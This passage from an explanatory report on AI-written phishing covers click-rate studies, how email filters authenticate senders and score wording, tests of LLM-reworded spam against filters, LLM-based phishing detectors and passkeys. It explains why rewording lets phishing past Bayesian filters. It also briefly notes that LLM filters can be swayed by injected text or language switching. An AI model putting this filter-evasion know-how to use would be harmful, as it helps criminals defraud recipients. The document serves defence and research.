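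Click rates depend heavily on the organisation and the lure, and have been above 30% in one workplace and below 4% in another. A high rate for LLM emails is therefore weak evidence that they fool people more often, unless human-written emails were sent to the same people at the same time. In studies that made this comparison, LLMs sometimes did better than human writers, sometimes worse and sometimes about the same.

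None of the experiments by Heiding and colleagues in 2023 and 2026 or by Czybik and colleagues varied language errors alone. To do that, researchers would take a real phishing email with mistakes, correct only the mistakes, and randomly assign people to receive one of the two versions from the same address. They would need many participants, because few people click on generic phishing. Suppose that 4% click on the version with errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, researchers would need about 1,900 people for each version, roughly as many as received each generic email at TU Braunschweig. To detect a rise to 5%, they would need about 6,700 for each. Even that one-point rise would matter to criminals, because it would mean 10,000 more clicks for every million emails delivered.

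## What email filters lose, and which warning signs remain

Click rates cover only the emails that reach an inbox. Before delivery, a filter scores each message and may block it or move it to the spam folder. The filter examines wording, but most of the other things it examines don't depend on how well the sender writes.

### What a filter examines

Filters usually begin with sender authentication, which checks whether a message really comes from the domain in the sender's address (the part after the @). SPF checks that the domain's owner has authorised the server that sent the message. DKIM checks a digital signature to confirm that the message came from someone who holds the domain's key and that nobody altered it on the way. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask filters to reject messages that fail. Together,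 these checks make it hard to send phishing from a bank's exact address. However, a criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and send messages that pass all three checks, because the criminal owns that domain.

The filter then looks up the reputation of the domain and the server. A new domain has no bad record, but filters start blocking it if it sends too much email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that buying replacement domains costs a phisher about one cent per email. Filters also compare links with lists of known malicious sites, and some filters open attachments on an isolated machine to see what the files do. A filter that protects many mailboxes can also look for repetition. If 500 employees receive almost the same message from a stranger within an hour, it is probably a mass mailing.

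LLMs mainly affect filters' checks on wording and repetition. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports a warning from the security company Kaseya that attackers no longer need templates, which filters used to detect by their repetition. But differently worded emails may still share a server, a domain or a link. Defenders can also catch AI-written material by other means. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes a password-phishing campaign that the company blocked even though the attackers had probably used AI-generated code to hide its harmful content.

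### Why rewording matters more than spelling

Many spam filters analyze a message's wording with a Bayesian classifier, which uses mail already labeled as spam or legitimate to estimate how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The classifier treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies these ratios. In the example below, half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1:1.

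| Invented figures | Ratio for each word | Odds of spam | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "winner" 20, "prize" 10, "recieve" 4 | 800:1 | 99.9% |
| Spelling corrected | "winner" 20, "prize" 10, "receive" 1 | 200:1 | 99.5% |
| Reworded | "selected" 2, "award" 1.5, "receive" 1 | 3:1 | 75% |

If the filter blocks anything above 95%, the email gets through when it is reworded but not when only its spelling is corrected. The classifier doesn't check spelling. It treats "recieve" like any other word, which counts against the email only if it has appeared more often in spam than in legitimate email. A misspelling that wasn't in the training data has little effect, so correcting "prizze" to "prize" would make this email easier to catch.

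LLM-written phishing seems to use more ordinary vocabulary. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compares the words in legitimate emails with those in older phishing and in phishing the researchers generated with LLMs. The LLM-written emails shared more vocabulary with the legitimate ones than the older phishing did.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested how well SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, detects spam reworded by a language model. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught. For comparison, they replaced typical spam words one at a time using a prepared list. They ran both tests twice, once with the emails' original headers (technical lines that record details such as a message's route) and once with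 most of the headers removed.

| Spam that SpamAssassin let through | Original headers | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the text | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91%) |
| Caught at first, then changed word by word | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
| Caught at first, then reworded by GPT-3.5 | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

Josten and Weis emphasise that SpamAssassin missed up to 73.7% of reworded spam, against at most 0.4% after simple word replacement, but those two figures come from tests with different headers. With the original headers, which are closer to what a working filter sees, SpamAssassin missed 9.4% of the reworded spam. That is still more than twenty times the rate for word replacement, but the filter caught nine in ten of the reworded emails. Removing the headers did far more damage than rewording, as the filter then missed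 91% of spam with unaltered text.

The test is also weaker evidence about Bayesian filtering than the paper's title suggests. SpamAssassin combines a Bayesian classifier with many fixed rules, and by default the classifier stays inactive until it has learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. Josten and Weis used the default settings and do not describe any training, so the fixed rules may have done much of the filtering. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and GPT-3.5 changed phrasing throughout each email, which is a much bigger change than correcting its spelling.

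### Tests on newer filters

Czybik and colleagues tested their phishing emails on the university's commercial filter, which flagged one of 3,949. Some of the emails were written by humans, so fluent AI text does not explain the filter's failure. The researchers sent the emails from domains they controlled, and the links led to a harmless training page, so the filter's reputation and link checks probably had little to detect. Filters might catch more real phishing emails, which link to fake login pages. The researchers also note that a filter could have caught their campaign by its repeated sender names, once somebody had noticed the pattern.

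How well filters catch AI-written phishing varies widely between email providers. In Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to Outlook, Gmail and Yahoo. Outlook let 96% through and Gmail 86%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also flagged 58–66% of the legitimate AI-written emails. The summary gives no rates for human-written phishing, so readers can't tell from it how much the AI wording contributed.

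Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors on human-written and LLM-written material, and nine did worse on the LLM-written material. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on the LLM-written material. The two kinds of material came from different collections, so some of the decline may reflect other differences between them.

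Chen and colleagues also looked at phishing emails that their best academic detector caught but their best industrial one missed. These emails were less likely to convey urgency than those both detectors caught, by 23 to 41 percentage points depending on which LLM wrote them. They also mentioned logins and accounts less often. A conversational style made no significant difference. The industrial detector, at least, seems to have missed these emails because they lacked familiar phishing demands rather than because they were fluent.

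Criminals can also adapt to filters. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* that a phishing kit on sale in 2026 automatically rewords blocked messages.

### Using LLMs to catch phishing

An LLM can assess what an email asks for as well as which words it contains. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Two models rated how suspicious each email was, and the researchers counted a rating above 50% as a detection.

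| Emails | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing, six sets | 100% of every set | 2–50%, depending on the set |
| Phishing by human experts | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online collections | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate emails | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails. All ten of its misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, so it caught every AI-written one despite the polished writing. It often cited the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. The AI-written emails all came from the researchers' own tool, though, which may have made them easier to recognise. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but this is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

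Both models are now old, and later tests show how much a model's results depend on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all with AI-written text. The models had to allow or block each email under ten sets of instructions. The table gives averages across the models for four of those sets.

| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
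|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| A balance of security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| None beyond the basic task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of phishing with the first set of instructions and 97% with the last. It did best when instructed to check whether the links in an email led to the sender's own domain, catching 93.7% of phishing and blocking only 3.8% of legitimate mail. Even that error rate would be a nuisance. In an inbox of 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, it would catch about 94 phishing emails and block about 376 legitimate ones.

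The domain check also worked partly because of how Litvak built the test. Links matched the sender's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls hosted on other domains. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with links like these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72. The model also missed more phishing emails when the phisher owned a domain and used it for both the address and the link. Its detection rate in those cases fell to 30%.

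Giving the model information from outside the email could reduce both kinds of mistake. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a system that gives an LLM some of the user's earlier legitimate mail and reputation data on domains and links, because LLMs working alone often produce too many false positives. The model can then compare the address on an invoice with the one the supplier has always used.

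Unlike older filters, LLM filters are vulnerable to text in an email that is meant to influence the model. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy for three leading models but warns that attackers could exploit them with such text or by switching languages. In an October 2026 test reported in *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), six models caught every phishing email from old public collections, but several did far worse on lures newly adapted to them. High scores on collections from the 2000s are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle current phishing.

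### Why detecting AI text is a weak defence

Even if LLMs write much of today's phishing, a filter that blocked LLM-written mail would also block many legitimate emails, because honest people use LLMs too. This approach might have worked when few of them did. Suppose LLMs write half of phishing emails and 30% of legitimate ones. In the same inbox of 10,000, a perfect detector of AI text would flag 50 phishing emails and 2,970 legitimate ones and miss the other 50 phishing emails, and real detectors would do worse.

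Such a filter would also penalise people who use an LLM to help them write in a second language. Detectors are still useful for estimating how much of a large batch of messages is LLM-written, as Hao and colleagues did for spam. But Chen and colleagues point out that detecting AI authorship does not show that a message is deceptive.

### What readers can still check

The sender's address remains useful, and it was what most often made participants in Heiding and colleagues' study suspicious. Readers need to check the full address, because a sender can choose any display name. Even a message from a familiar address can be phishing, since a criminal who has broken into a colleague's account can write from it.

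The request itself is harder to disguise. A criminal has to ask for something, such as a password, a payment or a click, and an LLM can make the request sound reasonable without making it expected. However well the email is written, a reader can check an unexpected request through a second channel, for example by calling a supplier on a number from an old invoice. A number taken from the email may lead to the criminal. For a login request, the reader can open the website from a bookmark instead of following the link.

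The NCSC's older advice was to look for misspellings, but official warnings in 2024 said that AI can remove them. A badly written email from a bank still deserves suspicion. Most other advice needs less revision. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, an August 2026 advice column for journalists, says that AI can make phishing more effective but that the core defences still apply.

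Teaching people these checks may not change their behaviour much. Litvak cites a controlled study by Rozema and Davis (2025) of 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing. Czybik and colleagues report that some studies have found a benefit from training and others little effect. In their own experiment, the familiar password scam had a lower click rate than similar emails the year before. Training might explain the drop, but they caution that staff holidays or inactive accounts could too.

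### Protection that does not depend on spotting phishing

Some defences work even when the reader is fooled. A passkey replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key, usually kept on the user's phone or computer. The browser will use the key only on the website for which the user created it, so the passkey does not work on a fake login page at a different address, however convincing the page looks. The user also has no password to type in by mistake.

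Older forms of multi-factor authentication, which require a second proof of identity such as a texted code, offer less protection. A victim can type the code into a fake page, and the criminal can immediately enter it on the real one. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes a criminal subscription service that personalises lures and gets around multi-factor authentication. Passkeys have limits too, since a criminal may persuade someone to approve access for a malicious app on the genuine website.

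Organisations can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access it needs and dividing networks so that one stolen login does not expose everything. These measures do not stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, because in BEC the victim makes the transfer from a genuine account. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve large payments and by confirming any change of bank details by telephone.
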